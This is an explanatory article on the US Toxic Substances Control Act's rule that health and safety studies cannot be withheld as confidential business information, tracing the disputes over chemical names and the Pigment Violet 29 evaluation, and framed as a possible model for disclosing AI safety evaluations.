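# The TSCA rule that health and safety studies cannot be kept confidential, and whether it could apply to AI safety evaluations

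## The rule and the law it belongs to

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the main United States law on industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it. Companies that make or import chemicals must give EPA information about them, and section 14 of the Act lets companies ask the agency to keep trade secrets and other confidential business information (CBI) from the public. That protection does not cover studies of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, which EPA may disclose even when the company that paid for them objects. Details in a study that reveal how a company makes the chemical, or the proportions in which it blends a mixture, remain protected.

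Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position when they test their models for dangerous capabilities. The results bear on public safety, but the reports may also contain trade secrets. Whether a rule like TSCA's could work for those reports depends on how it works for chemicals, which is determined by the wording of a few clauses.

### The Act and the chemicals it covers

U.S. Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) became law on October 11, 1976. Its stated purpose was to require tests of certain chemicals and, where necessary, restrict their use. Congress found that some of the many chemicals constantly being developed and produced may present an unreasonable risk of injury. It also set a national policy that "adequate information should be developed" about the effects of chemicals on health and the environment, as worded in EPA's *Toxic Substances Control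 Act* (2016), the agency's integrated copy of the amended law.

TSCA defines a chemical substance as any organic or inorganic substance of a particular molecular identity. A mixture is a combination of two or more such substances that does not occur in nature and, with a narrow exception, does not result from a chemical reaction. Importing a chemical counts as manufacturing it. Congress excluded several kinds of product, including pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices, tobacco and nuclear material. For pesticides, food and drugs, the exclusion depends on use, so TSCA can cover a compound sold as a solvent but not the same compound sold as a pesticide.

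In 2016 Congress heavily amended TSCA through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which rewrote all of section 14. TSCA's sections are numbered differently in the U.S. Code, where section 14 is 15 U.S.C. 2613. The Code numbers for the other sections are 2602 for section 3 (definitions), 2603 for section 4 (testing), 2604 for section 5 (new chemicals), and 2607 for section 8 (reporting).

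### How studies reach EPA

Section 14 applies to information that EPA already has, so the routes by which studies arrive matter as much as the disclosure rule.

A company must generally send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, meaning one not yet on EPA's published inventory. The notice requirement also covers existing chemicals that a company wants to put to a use EPA has designated as a significant new use. The notice must contain any information in the company's possession or control about the chemical's effects on health or the environment, and describe any other such information the company knows of or could reasonably find. The company may not begin production until EPA has reviewed the notice and decided whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, is not likely to present one, or comes with too little information to judge.

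EPA must publish an announcement in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, within five working days of receiving a notice. The announcement gives the chemical's intended uses and identifies it, normally by generic class only. Interested persons may examine the notice itself, but only the parts that can be disclosed under the confidentiality rules in section 14.

EPA can also require tests. Under section 4, it must do so if a chemical may present an unreasonable risk, existing information is insufficient to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and testing is necessary to fill the gap. Instead of finding a possible risk, EPA can find that the chemical is produced in large volumes and that there is substantial release into the environment or substantial human exposure. Depending on the ground for testing, EPA acts by rule, by order or by a consent agreement with the company.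 It can also require new information that it needs to review a premanufacture notice or carry out a formal risk evaluation of an existing chemical, but it must then explain why it needs the information and how it used what was already available.

Section 8 lets EPA collect studies that companies have already done. The U.S. Code's *Reporting and retention of information* directs EPA to write rules requiring manufacturers, processors and distributors to submit lists of health and safety studies. The lists cover studies that a company conducted or commissioned at any time, and those it knows of or could reasonably find out about. EPA can then require copies, including from anyone else who has a listed study. Congress has sometimes ordered a broader collection for particular chemicals. In 2019 it told EPA to require every company that had manufactured per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS,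 a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals) in any year since 2011 to report on them, including all existing information on their health and environmental effects.

Section 8 also requires substantial risk notices. A company that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk of injury must tell EPA immediately, unless it knows that EPA has already been adequately informed. The duty applies to "information", so a company cannot wait for a finished study. Companies must also keep records of alleged significant adverse reactions, for 30 years if they concern employees' health and for five years otherwise, and must give EPA copies on request.

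### What FOIA Exemption 4 protects

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person. A chemical company's production method is an obvious candidate, and so is an unpublished toxicity study, since the company paid for it and a competitor might save money by having it.

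FOIA's exemptions generally permit an agency to withhold records without obliging it to. For TSCA information Congress went further and made withholding a duty. Section 14(a), as it now stands in the U.S. Code, forbids EPA to disclose information that meets three conditions:

- it falls within Exemption 4;
- EPA received or obtained it under TSCA;
- the company has met the requirements for claiming confidentiality, which include asserting the claim when it submits the information.

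An official who knows that information is protected and willfully discloses it to someone not entitled to it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

The last sentence of section 14(a) limits how EPA can defend a refusal in court. When a requester sues over a denial based on section 14(a), EPA may not rely on FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers information that a separate statute makes secret. EPA must show that the information qualifies as a trade secret or as confidential commercial information. Without this limit, EPA might have argued that section 14 itself makes the information secret and that the judge need not examine anything else.

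### Health and safety studies lose that protection

Section 14(b)(2) provides that the ban on disclosure in section 14(a) "does not prohibit the disclosure of" health and safety studies submitted under TSCA. This exception also covers information that EPA has taken or received from such a study, so a data table or a summary loses protection along with the full report.

Under section 3(8), a study counts as a health and safety study if it examines "any effect" that a chemical or mixture has on health, the environment or both. Congress specified that the term includes the information underlying a study, epidemiological work, studies of workers' exposure, toxicological, clinical and ecological studies, and any test performed under TSCA. A study counts whether or not it finds harm, and an exposure study counts even if it measures only how much of a chemical reaches workers. The words "underlying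 information" mean that the definition covers the data behind a study's published conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. It was less clear how much of the surrounding report also belongs to the "study", and a federal appeals court ruled on that in 2024.

A study must also concern a chemical that meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that someone has offered the chemical for commercial distribution by the date EPA is to disclose the study. A study that did not meet this condition when the company submitted it can therefore meet it later, once the chemical goes on sale.

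The alternative condition is met if section 4 requires testing of the chemical or section 5 requires notification for it, whether or not anyone has offered the chemical for sale. Since a company must normally file a premanufacture notice before it makes a new chemical, the health studies in that notice can become available to the public while EPA is still reviewing the notice. Together, the two conditions exclude few substances, mainly those that nobody has offered for sale and that are under no testing or notice requirement, such as a compound that has not left a company's research laboratory.

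If a document contains a health and safety study and the chemical meets either condition, everything in the study loses confidentiality protection except two kinds of information. The law does not require a finding that the chemical is dangerous, and it does not require EPA to weigh the public's interest in the study against the company's interest in secrecy.

### The two limits, in 1976 and in 2016

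The exceptions concern process information and mixture proportions. Congress protected both in the original Act and reworded the sentence containing these exceptions in 2016. The earlier version appears in the U.S. Code under *Disclosure of data*, the section's heading until then.

| | 1976 wording | 2016 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What EPA still may not give out under this paragraph | "any data" | "any information, including formulas (including molecular structures)" |
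| Process information | data "which discloses processes used in the manufacturing or processing" | information "that discloses processes used in the manufacturing or processing" |
| Mixture proportions | data "disclosing the portion of the mixture comprised by any of the chemical substances" | "the portion of the mixture comprised by any of the chemical substances" |

The change from "data" to "information" runs through the 2016 amendments, including the definition of a health and safety study. The reference to formulas and molecular structures is new. Congress wrote them as examples of information "that discloses processes" or, for a mixture, its proportions. This wording is relevant to a long argument between EPA, companies and environmental groups over whether a company may keep the exact name of a chemical out of a published study. The two alternative conditions did not change in substance,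 and both appear in a 2014 copy of the U.S. Code.

Under these limits, section 14(b)(2) does not authorize disclosure of process information or mixture proportions. They fall back under the general rule in (a), which protects them only if they qualify under Exemption 4. A company that has described its manufacturing process in a trade journal will struggle to claim that the same description is confidential in a toxicity report.

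Suppose a company files a premanufacture notice for a new solvent and attaches a 28-day feeding study in rats. The report gives the doses, the animals' weights, the results for each animal and the pathologist's conclusions. An appendix records the catalyst and reaction temperature used to make the test batch. The company has also tested a cleaning fluid that contains the solvent, and the report on that test gives the percentage of each ingredient. A member of the public who asks for both reports can expect to receive the doses, the individual results and the conclusions, but the company can still claim protection for the catalyst, the temperature and the percentages.

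### Mixed documents and requests from the public

Reports to EPA often mix information that the public may see with information that it may not. Under section 14(b)(1), which had no counterpart in the 1976 text, protected information stays protected even when it is mixed with unprotected information. For example, a customer list does not become public because it is in the same volume as a toxicity study. But a company cannot shield a study by mixing trade secrets into it, because the unprotected parts stay unprotected and EPA has to separate them from the rest.

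Section 14(b)(5) bars EPA from using Exemption 4, FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information, to deny a request for information that subsection (b) leaves unprotected. This gives requesters a rule they can enforce. The 1976 Act had a similar clause for health and safety studies. Without such a clause, EPA could have accepted that section 14(a) no longer prohibited disclosure and still refused the request under Exemption 4.

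Section 14(b)(2) lifts a prohibition on disclosure but does not order EPA to publish. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Judge Edwards, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, read the Act as permitting EPA to disclose unprotected information without generally requiring it to. Where Congress wanted publication, it said so expressly, as it did for the risk evaluations that EPA must make available to the public. If no such provision covers a study, someone usually has to request it. When EPA answered public comments on its 2023 confidentiality regulations, it explained that it did not intend the word "may" in them to cast doubt on disclosure once a request arrives.

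### What the rule does not reach

The rule covers studies submitted under TSCA and information that EPA has obtained from them, but it does not require anyone to run a test. A report in a company's own files is not covered until it reaches EPA by one of the routes described above. A company filing a premanufacture notice, for example, must hand over the information it has, but if it has never tested the chemical, it has no results to hand over. Since 2020 EPA has warned submitters, through a pop-up message in its filing system, that it may use default values where a notice lacks information. If there is too little information for a reasoned evaluation, EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical to the extent necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, and it can require testing. These powers give companies a reason to produce data, but they come from sections 4 and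 5. A disclosure rule copied without them would apply only to studies that happened to exist and reach the agency.

The rule also covers only business confidentiality. Section 14(b)(2) lifts the prohibition in section 14(a), and section 14(b)(5) takes away FOIA's Exemption 4. EPA can still use FOIA's other exemptions where their conditions are met. For example, if an epidemiological study of factory workers included medical details that could identify individuals, EPA could consider the exemption for personal privacy. So EPA may not have to release a study in full even after the study has lost its protection as CBI.

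### Disclosure to prevent an unreasonable risk

Section 14(d) contains separate exceptions for information that is validly confidential. Most allow disclosure only to particular recipients, such as federal officials with health or environmental duties, states that have agreed to protect the information, treating physicians, and first responders in an emergency. Section 14(d)(3) goes further by requiring EPA to disclose confidential information once it has determined that doing so is necessary to guard against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

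EPA can use this power to disclose some information that the rule on health studies does not cover. The two limits restrict only what section 14(b)(2) authorizes, so EPA could disclose a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture under (d)(3) if people needed that information to avoid harm. EPA must first make a determination about the particular risk, however, whereas a person who requests a health and safety study does not have to wait for one.

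The power dates from 1976. In 2016 Congress required EPA to judge the risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk, and to consider groups that are especially exposed or susceptible, which can include children, pregnant women and workers. EPA must normally give the company 15 days' notice, during which the company can ask a federal district court to stop the disclosure. If EPA determines that disclosure is necessary to protect against an imminent and substantial harm, it may now disclose without notice, whereas the 1976 Act required at least 24 hours' notice in such cases.

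## Chemical names in health studies and EPA's 2010 policy

In November 2009 the chemical company BASF sent EPA a substantial risk notice about a study in rats. Mean fetal weight was 70% of the control group's. Two fetuses had cleft palates, four had anasarca (swelling throughout the body) and fourteen had malrotated limbs. EPA put the notice on its website, but BASF had withheld the chemical's name as confidential. The public version used the name "Optionally Substituted Aromatic Substance", which could describe a vast number of compounds.

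Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law organization, cited this notice as an example of a study that the public could not use. Workers who handled aromatic compounds could not tell whether the results applied to the ones they handled. Scientists could not look for the chemical in blood or river water, or compare the results with other studies of it.

Congress removed confidentiality protection from health and safety studies in 1976. EPA, the chemical industry and environmental groups disagreed about whether this exposed the chemical's name as well as the results. Until 2010, EPA mostly accepted companies' confidentiality claims without reviewing them.

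### How often companies claimed the name

The most detailed early figures come from a review that EPA commissioned from Hampshire Research Associates. Sheila Ferguson and colleagues completed it in March 1992, using EPA's internal databases and its records of TSCA submissions from 1979 to 1990. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarizes the findings. Richard Denison was a senior scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group that campaigned for disclosure.

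Companies made confidentiality claims in more than 25% of substantial risk notices, and in 80% of those notices they hid the chemical's identity. At least one notice in five therefore reported a substantial risk from a chemical that the public could not identify. Companies also made claims in more than 20% of all health and safety studies and more than 90% of premanufacture notices.

Confidentiality claims became more common over the period these averages cover. Between 1983 and 1985, 15% to 18% of substantial risk notices contained claims, but by 1990 the share was 48%. Companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70% of premanufacture notices in the first four years of the program, and in 92% in 1990. Until 1982, EPA required companies to justify their claims about new chemicals when they made them. Claims rose sharply after EPA dropped that requirement, and Denison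 considers this change one of the causes.

Companies had little reason not to claim confidentiality. Often they only had to check a box, and they faced no penalty for a false claim. To overturn a claim, EPA typically had to ask the company for its reasons, review them, seek the company's consent to release the information and, if that failed, persuade EPA's lawyers to issue a denial. It then had to wait 30 days in case the company went to court.

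A 1990 pilot program provides better evidence that claims were invalid than the high rate of claims does. EPA challenged every claim in a sizable group of health and safety submissions, and the companies withdrew or narrowed all of them. One company had hidden both its own name and the chemical's in a substantial risk notice. It said it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" while it did more research, which is a worry about reputation rather than trade secrets. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that EPA was reviewing about 14 claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of those it challenged. This is weaker evidence than the pilot, because EPA may have picked the claims that looked worst.

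By then companies were claiming chemical names as confidential more often. According to EPA statistics cited by Earthjustice, nearly 70% of substantial risk notices in fiscal years 2006 to 2009 included confidentiality claims, and more than 40% included a claim for the chemical's identity.

The 1992 review also compared TSCA with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal program under which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. In 1988 companies filed more than 70,000 inventory forms and made only 23 trade secret claims. The comparison is imperfect because the inventory covers a published list of known chemicals, while many TSCA submissions concern new ones. But the inventory's rules also required companies to justify each claim when they made it and have a senior official certify it, and companies faced penalties for false claims.

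### The January and May policies

EPA keeps an inventory of the chemicals in commerce in the United States. Part of it is public, and the rest lists chemicals for which companies have claimed their presence on the inventory as confidential. On January 21, 2010, EPA announced that it expected to reject a confidentiality claim for a chemical's name in a substantial risk notice if the chemical was already on the public part of the inventory. EPA reasoned that the name was already available, and so was anything a reader could work out from it about processes or proportions.

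This left out chemicals on the confidential part of the inventory and studies that reached EPA by other routes. The agency addressed both on May 27 in EPA's *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities* (2010). It would now review claims to chemical names in all health and safety studies submitted under TSCA, including claims that companies had made in earlier years. It expected to deny a claim if three conditions held:

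- the company had submitted the name as part of a health and safety study, or of data from one, to which section 14(b) applied;
- the name did not explicitly contain process information;
- the name did not reveal the proportions of a mixture.

The May notice described a general practice and was not binding by itself. EPA would make a binding decision by sending a company a letter about a particular chemical. According to EPA's *Basic Information on Effort to Review Claims of Confidential Business Information (CBI)*, the agency would publish the information on the 31st day after the company received the letter unless the company challenged the decision in court.

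New chemicals had an additional exception. Since 1983, EPA's regulations on premanufacture notices had let a company keep a chemical's name confidential if the name was "not necessary to interpret a health and safety study" (40 CFR 720.90). The Act itself contained no such exception. In May 2010, EPA left the exception in place but said it would interpret it narrowly.

### The legal dispute over names

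The American Chemistry Council (ACC), the chemical industry's main trade association, attacked the policy in a white paper in January 2012. Earthjustice, EDF and six other groups answered the white paper on March 1 in a letter to the White House office that reviews draft regulations. *TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* (Duvall and Franz, 2012), published two months after the white paper, argued against the policy. Mark Duvall was a lawyer at Beveridge & Diamond, and Christina Franz was a senior director at ACC.

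Both sides accepted that a confidential name stays protected if it would reveal a process or the proportions of a mixture, and that section 14(b) does not cover chemicals still in research and development. Both also wanted companies to justify confidentiality claims when they made them and to renew them periodically. They disagreed about whether to protect other confidential names when the chemical is on the market or subject to a testing or notice requirement.

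Duvall and Franz argued that section 14(b) is about information on health and environmental effects. It does not mention chemical names, so in their view a confidential name in a study remains protected under the general rule in section 14(a). As support, they cited EPA's regulations on section 8(d), under which it collects existing studies. The regulations allowed companies to withhold their names, financial statistics and product codes, although Congress had written no exception for these. Duvall and Franz reasoned that the two limits in the Act therefore could not be the only ones.

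Earthjustice drew the opposite conclusion from the law's silence on chemical names, arguing that Congress had listed two exceptions and could have added chemical names to them. It also argued that a company's finances do not help anyone interpret a study, whereas the results mean little without the chemical's name. It quoted the 1992 review's doubt that any reputable scientist would call the name unnecessary.

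This answers the point about product codes well. EPA's regulations treated chemical identity as part of a health and safety study, or as data underlying it. Duvall and Franz accepted that the name can reasonably count as underlying data when it does not appear in the report. They therefore needed an exception for information inside the study, but their examples were of information that arguably lies outside it.

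They also noted that section 14(b) does not require EPA to publish anything. But if the section left chemical names unprotected, EPA could withhold a name only until somebody requested it, since the agency could not refuse the request under Exemption 4.

#### The announcement of a new chemical

Congress allowed the Federal Register announcement of a new chemical to use a generic name. Duvall and Franz thought it would make no sense for Congress also to expose the exact name in a study attached to the chemical's premanufacture notice. Earthjustice replied that Congress had made the announcement provision "subject to" section 14 and applied it only to the announcement.

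Earthjustice also pointed to section 4, on required testing, which has no instruction to use generic names. A 1975 House bill had included such an instruction. Earthjustice argued that Congress deliberately left it out of the final Act, whereas Duvall and Franz took the earlier bill as a sign that Congress wanted EPA to balance disclosure against secrecy in section 4 as well. The deletion fits Earthjustice's view better, though it does not prove what Congress thought about section 14.

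#### What Congress heard and wrote

Duvall and Franz relied heavily on the 1975 hearings, where even some advocates of disclosure accepted protection for certain details. Anita Johnson of the Public Citizen Health Research Group supported withholding "secret formulas and secret manufacturing methods". Jacqueline Warren of EDF said that companies might have a legitimate claim if a study gave detailed information about the chemical itself. Earthjustice answered that Johnson had spoken of formulas and methods, which need not include a chemical's name. It said that the full exchange with Warren distinguished manufacturing details from the chemical's identity, and it warned against treating witnesses' statements as the view of Congress.

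The House committee's 1976 report is better evidence. In a passage on mixtures, the committee wrote that it wanted to protect the "specific formulation of a mixture" but did not intend to stop EPA from disclosing the chemicals in a mixture "by their order of quantity". Because EPA can hardly list chemicals in order without naming them, Earthjustice read the passage as showing that Congress meant to keep the percentages confidential but have the names disclosed.

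Duvall and Franz traced the phrase to a 1966 law on consumer packaging, which provided for labels listing ingredients in decreasing order but did not require companies to reveal trade secrets. They argued that the committee intended the same arrangement. This is possible, but the committee did not repeat the packaging law's exception for trade secrets. They had firmer support in the committee's assurance that section 14 would protect the "competitive position" of companies supplying information, although the committee was describing the section as a whole and did not specify the limits of that protection.

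Both sides also drew on pesticide law. In March 1976, EPA's General Counsel concluded that pesticide test data were not confidential but that secret formulas were. The House introduced the bill containing the future section 14(b) in May, and Duvall and Franz inferred that Congress had adopted the same distinction. Earthjustice compared TSCA's wording with Congress's 1978 amendments to the pesticide statute, which protected the "identity or percentage quantity" of certain added ingredients, while TSCA protected only the proportions. The difference shows that Congress knew how to protect a name, but a 1978 law is weak evidence of what Congress intended in 1976.

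#### The 1983 compromise and the value of a secret name

The industry had a stronger argument based on EPA's own history. When EPA adopted the regulation on new chemicals in 1983, it said that it was balancing the need for confidentiality against the need to understand health studies. It hoped that companies would choose generic names specific enough for readers to interpret the results. Duvall and Franz presented the 2010 policy as a reversal of nearly 30 years of practice. But EPA had also said in its 1983 explanation that the name is always part of the study and is subject to section 14(b), so it had softened the rule without disputing that the rule applied to names.

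Companies had a real commercial reason to keep chemical names confidential. Duvall and Franz wrote that a new chemical or mixture usually takes millions of dollars to develop, and that companies often cannot patent it. Small businesses often innovate by combining existing chemicals, and these combinations are even harder to patent. If EPA publishes the name, a competitor gets the result of this work without paying for it. In 1983, EPA had recognized a related industry concern that needless disclosure would penalize the companies that conducted health studies.

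Earthjustice objected that ACC had not quantified the harm. It cited an EPA official's statement that more than 80% of premanufacture notices contained no health and safety study, so the policy would not affect most new chemicals. It also suggested that EPA could withhold the company's name instead of the chemical's where publishing both would hurt the company's competitive position. That would hide who made the chemical, but competitors would still learn that someone had found it worth testing.

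#### Whether a generic name is enough

As a compromise, industry proposed using a generic name that described the chemical's structure without identifying it exactly. Duvall and Franz tested the idea by searching Toxline, a database of toxicology literature, for chemicals whose names EPA had recently made public. For one chemical, searching for the exact name or registry number found no studies, but searching for "salicylaldehyde", taken from the generic name, found 279. They concluded that a generic name can be more useful than the real one.

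The searches show that studies of related compounds exist, which may help a reader when nobody has published anything on the chemical itself. They do not show that readers can do without the exact name. Earthjustice pointed out that researchers who have the exact name can also search for the generic one, but that nobody can identify the chemical from the generic name alone.

Generic names also varied in how much they disclosed about a chemical. EPA's 1985 guidance allowed a company to hide which atoms occupied 11 positions in a fluorinated compound. Earthjustice said that the resulting name could in theory cover millions of chemicals, and that replacing one halogen, such as fluorine, with another can change a compound's toxicity considerably. Many companies did not follow even this guidance. In January 2012, EPA received substantial risk notices in which the only public names were "Confidential",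 "Substance A" and "Substance B".

### When a name discloses a process

Even if a name is part of the study, EPA cannot release it under section 14(b) if it "discloses processes". In 2010, EPA said that a name does this only when it explicitly contains process information. EPA gave "formaldehyde" as an example of a name that does not. Chemists know that oxidizing methanol produces formaldehyde, but the name doesn't include that information.

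By contrast, EPA expected to protect polymer names such as "safflower oil, polymer with adipic acid, glycerol and phthalic anhydride" when companies claimed them as confidential. This name lists materials that the manufacturer reacts together, so it reveals something about how the company makes the polymer. The same applied to some petroleum products, such as a distillate whose name includes the words "chemically neutralized". If readers did not need the process information to identify the substance, EPA might release the name with that part removed.

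Companies objected that competitors can learn how a chemical is made from its name, even when the name does not describe the process. Denison welcomed the May policy in his post *A thing of beauty*, and the trade association GMA replied in a comment. It compared a chemical's identity to a roadmap that anyone with an experienced chemist and a laboratory could often use to find a way to make the chemical.

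EPA answered that in such a case the competitor works out the process from its own expertise and research, or from public sources, and the agency has disclosed only the end product. It also argued that the industry's reading would nearly nullify the rule. A skilled chemist can suggest a way to make most compounds, so under that reading EPA could rarely disclose a name.

The second argument is a persuasive objection to protecting every name, but it does not show that EPA drew the line in the right place. Formaldehyde is an easy example because the way to make it is common knowledge, so a manufacturer has no secret to lose. A new compound that chemists can make economically by only one route would be a harder case. Its name might reveal the whole process to a competitor, yet EPA's test would not protect the name. The safflower polymer's name reveals the starting materials but not the temperature,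 the catalyst or the order of the steps, and EPA's test would protect it. The test is easy to apply, but its results depend more on how chemists name different kinds of substance than on how much a competitor would learn.

Duvall and Franz quoted a 1980 government report which warned that naming a chemical in a health study may show competitors that a company uses it in a particular manufacturing process. The report singled out catalysts and intermediates, which competitors may be unable to detect in the finished product. In such cases, the secret is how the company makes a different chemical. The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover that secret, since Congress did not limit the exception to the process for making the chemical in the study.

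### What EPA released

In February 2011 EPA sent its first denial letters under the new policy, to five companies about 14 chemicals. On March 24 it published 42 documents with the chemicals' names restored. Denison (2011), in *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies*, counted 41 substantial risk notices among them and one study submitted under section 8(d).

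At least 11 of the 42 came from DuPont, and most of these contained a statement that the company had reviewed its old claims at EPA's request and agreed to disclosure. Five came from the fragrance maker Givaudan and three from Procter & Gamble. Ten still had the company's name blacked out. EPA staff told Denison that the release included every study named in the February letters, so he inferred that none of the five companies had gone to court.

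EPA announced in June 2011 that it had removed confidentiality claims for more than 150 chemicals. Companies continued to give up some claims voluntarily. EPA explained in *Policy Changes To Ensure CBI Is Claimed Only for Appropriate Information* that a company might agree that a claim had been wrong from the start, or might no longer consider the information secret. Duvall and Franz objected that EPA went too far when it named the ingredients of a Procter & Gamble mixture that the company had described as still in research. They argued that section 14(b) does not cover such mixtures.

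In another of the newly opened files, the missing name concealed which chemical a health warning was about. A company submitted a premanufacture notice for a "Halogenated Alkane" in 1999 and reported in 2002 that production had started. The attached safety data sheet warned of possible birth defects and of damage to the liver, kidneys and lining of the nose. EPA later disclosed that the chemical was 1,1,1,3,3-pentachloropropane. Earthjustice acknowledged that the company had given up its claim to the name in 2002 and that EPA had kept the name secret by mistake for years afterwards. The case is therefore better evidence of how EPA handled claims than of companies refusing to disclose names.

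The backlog was much larger than these releases. EPA's strategic plan for fiscal years 2011 to 2015 set a target of reviewing more than 22,000 older cases in which companies had claimed a chemical's identity as confidential, and challenging the claims where appropriate. PCI Magazine's *EPA Releases Formerly Confidential Chemical Information* later reported that EPA had made public 577 chemical identities and more than 1,000 health and safety studies since 2009.

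Dividing 577 by 22,000 would not give a success rate. The 22,000 cases only potentially contained health studies, and EPA might find a claim valid after reviewing it. The 577 total also starts in 2009, a year before the new policy, and may include some of the 530 names that EPA moved to the public inventory as a separate step in July 2009. The number of studies is therefore a better guide to what the public gained, though it also covers the period from 2009.

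### The draft rule and the end of section 720.90

EPA planned to delete the 1983 exception for chemical names that readers did not need, along with a similar one for microorganisms. It sent a draft rule (RIN 2070-AJ87) to the White House budget office on December 27, 2011.

Industry representatives discussed the proposal with the budget office in January 2012, and Duvall and Franz urged EPA to abandon it. Earthjustice asked the office to let EPA publish the draft for public comment, but it was still unpublished at the end of February. The draft did not achieve its purpose, and the exception for new chemicals was still in force more than eleven years later, as the text in J. J. Keller's *Data from health and safety studies* (2023) shows.

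Under the last version of section 720.90, a company that wanted to keep a chemical's name secret after production began had to renew its claim and explain whether it relied on one of the Act's two limits or on the 1983 exception. If EPA accepted the claim, it published the study with a generic name for the chemical.

EPA removed all of 40 CFR 720.90, effective August 7, 2023. On August 13, 2026, the section was absent from *Confidentiality and Public Access to Information* in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. Companies submitting premanufacture notices must now follow the general procedures for confidentiality claims in 40 CFR part 703. Part 703 takes its basic definition of a health and safety study from section 720.3, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. Under section 720.3 as it stood in 2012, chemical identity was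 always part of such a study.

Part 703 also lists information that does not count as part of a study. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) describes these exclusions, which include company names, internal product codes and financial data, but not the name of the tested chemical.

### What the 2016 wording changed

Congress amended the Act in 2016, before EPA removed the section, to add the reference to formulas and molecular structures. A structure still has to fall within one of the two limits, so it is hard to argue that Congress gave chemical names and structures blanket protection. Congress had six years' experience of EPA's policy in 2016 and could have added names as a third exception.

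But the new words are also hard to reconcile with the test that EPA announced in 2010. A molecular structure shows which atoms a compound contains and how they are joined. It does not normally show how the compound is made, and the structure of a single chemical does not show its share of a mixture. If only explicit process information counted, structures would almost never qualify, and Congress would have had little reason to mention them. The addition makes more sense if a structure can sometimes disclose a process to a reader who knows enough chemistry.

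The amendments therefore did not settle the dispute. They support the environmental groups' view that there is no general exception for chemical names, but they also strengthen companies' argument that some names disclose a process without describing it. Congress did not say how much of the process a competitor must be able to work out from a name, or how easily, for the name to count as disclosing it.

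Congress did change how EPA handles confidentiality claims. A company that claims a specific chemical identity is confidential must now state that it has a reasonable basis to believe competitors could not readily discover it through reverse engineering (Environmental Defense Fund, 2020). EPA must rule within 90 days on every such claim made since the amendments if the chemical is or has been offered commercially. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews and justifies them again. However, the company does not have to substantiate a confidentiality claim for a chemical's identity before the chemical goes on sale.

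EPA has applied the two limits directly in some newer regulations. Under its PFAS reporting rule, a company that submits a health and safety study may claim confidentiality only for process information and mixture proportions, according to eCFR. The rule has no separate exception for a chemical name that readers are said not to need.

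## Pigment Violet 29 and fluorinated containers, two disputes over withheld studies

BASF's 2009 notice let the public see what had happened to the rats but not which chemical had caused it. Two later disputes were over withheld test results for known chemicals. In 2018 EPA proposed to find that Pigment Violet 29 posed no unreasonable risk, relying on 24 studies that it would not publish. In 2023 two advocacy groups began asking EPA for the results of tests on plastic containers in which fluorination had created toxic by-products. The company that fluorinated the containers claimed the results as CBI.

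### The draft evaluation of Pigment Violet 29

Pigment Violet 29 (PV29) is a colorant for inks, paints, coatings and plastics. In December 2016 EPA selected it as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate under the amended Act. In these evaluations, EPA determines whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. EPA published its draft evaluation of PV29, the first draft of the ten, on November 15, 2018, and proposed to find no unreasonable risk.

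Of the 24 studies, 17 dealt with hazards to human health, three with hazards to the environment, two with the pigment's fate in the environment and two with its physical and chemical properties. These figures are EPA's, as quoted in Denison's *The Trump EPA’s latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal* (December 2018). EPA wrote in the draft that it would not reproduce the full reports because their owners had claimed business confidentiality, and that TSCA protected them as CBI.

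Instead of publishing the reports, EPA linked to summaries that companies had written to register the pigment in the European Union. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, anyone can read these "robust summaries", but the companies keep the full reports. Denison found that four of the 24 studies had no public summary. A summary gives the results its author selected, so without the full report an outside toxicologist cannot check the count of affected animals or judge whether the laboratory was right to dismiss an effect as chance.

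EPA referred to the owners only as European companies. In its *Summary of EPN Comments on Review of Recently Released BASF Studies PV29* (2019), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, linked BASF to the confidentiality claim.

The arrangement resembled one that the American Chemistry Council had proposed after EPA drafted a rule in 2011 requiring tests of several chemicals. The council opposed the rule and suggested that EPA instead obtain existing studies from the European Chemicals Agency, withhold them from the public and let people read the companies' summaries. EPA was then considering a subpoena to get the studies from the companies. Denison argued that the agency had now adopted the industry's plan, and pointed out that a former senior official of the council was in effect running the TSCA office. That is a reason for suspicion, but EPA soon gave a legal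 explanation that can be assessed separately.

Denison also noticed that EPA had recently proposed to bar itself from using any study whose underlying data were not public. Scientists had objected that the rule would exclude research containing private medical details. Yet EPA used studies with nonpublic data for PV29, even though the Act expressly removes confidentiality from health studies.

EDF also complained that there were no data on the pigment's chronic effects and that EPA had not used its power to require any. Releasing all 24 reports would have shown how well the companies had done the tests they chose to run, but it would not have supplied the missing data.

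### Studies that companies sent voluntarily

Denison argued that the reports were health and safety studies of PV29, a chemical already on the market, and that section 14(b)(2) denies protection to such studies without distinguishing full reports from summaries. EPA had not mentioned this exception in the draft. By December 17, six advocacy groups had called the withholding illegal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Activists Rip EPA Move to Withhold Chemical Health, Safety Data* (2018).

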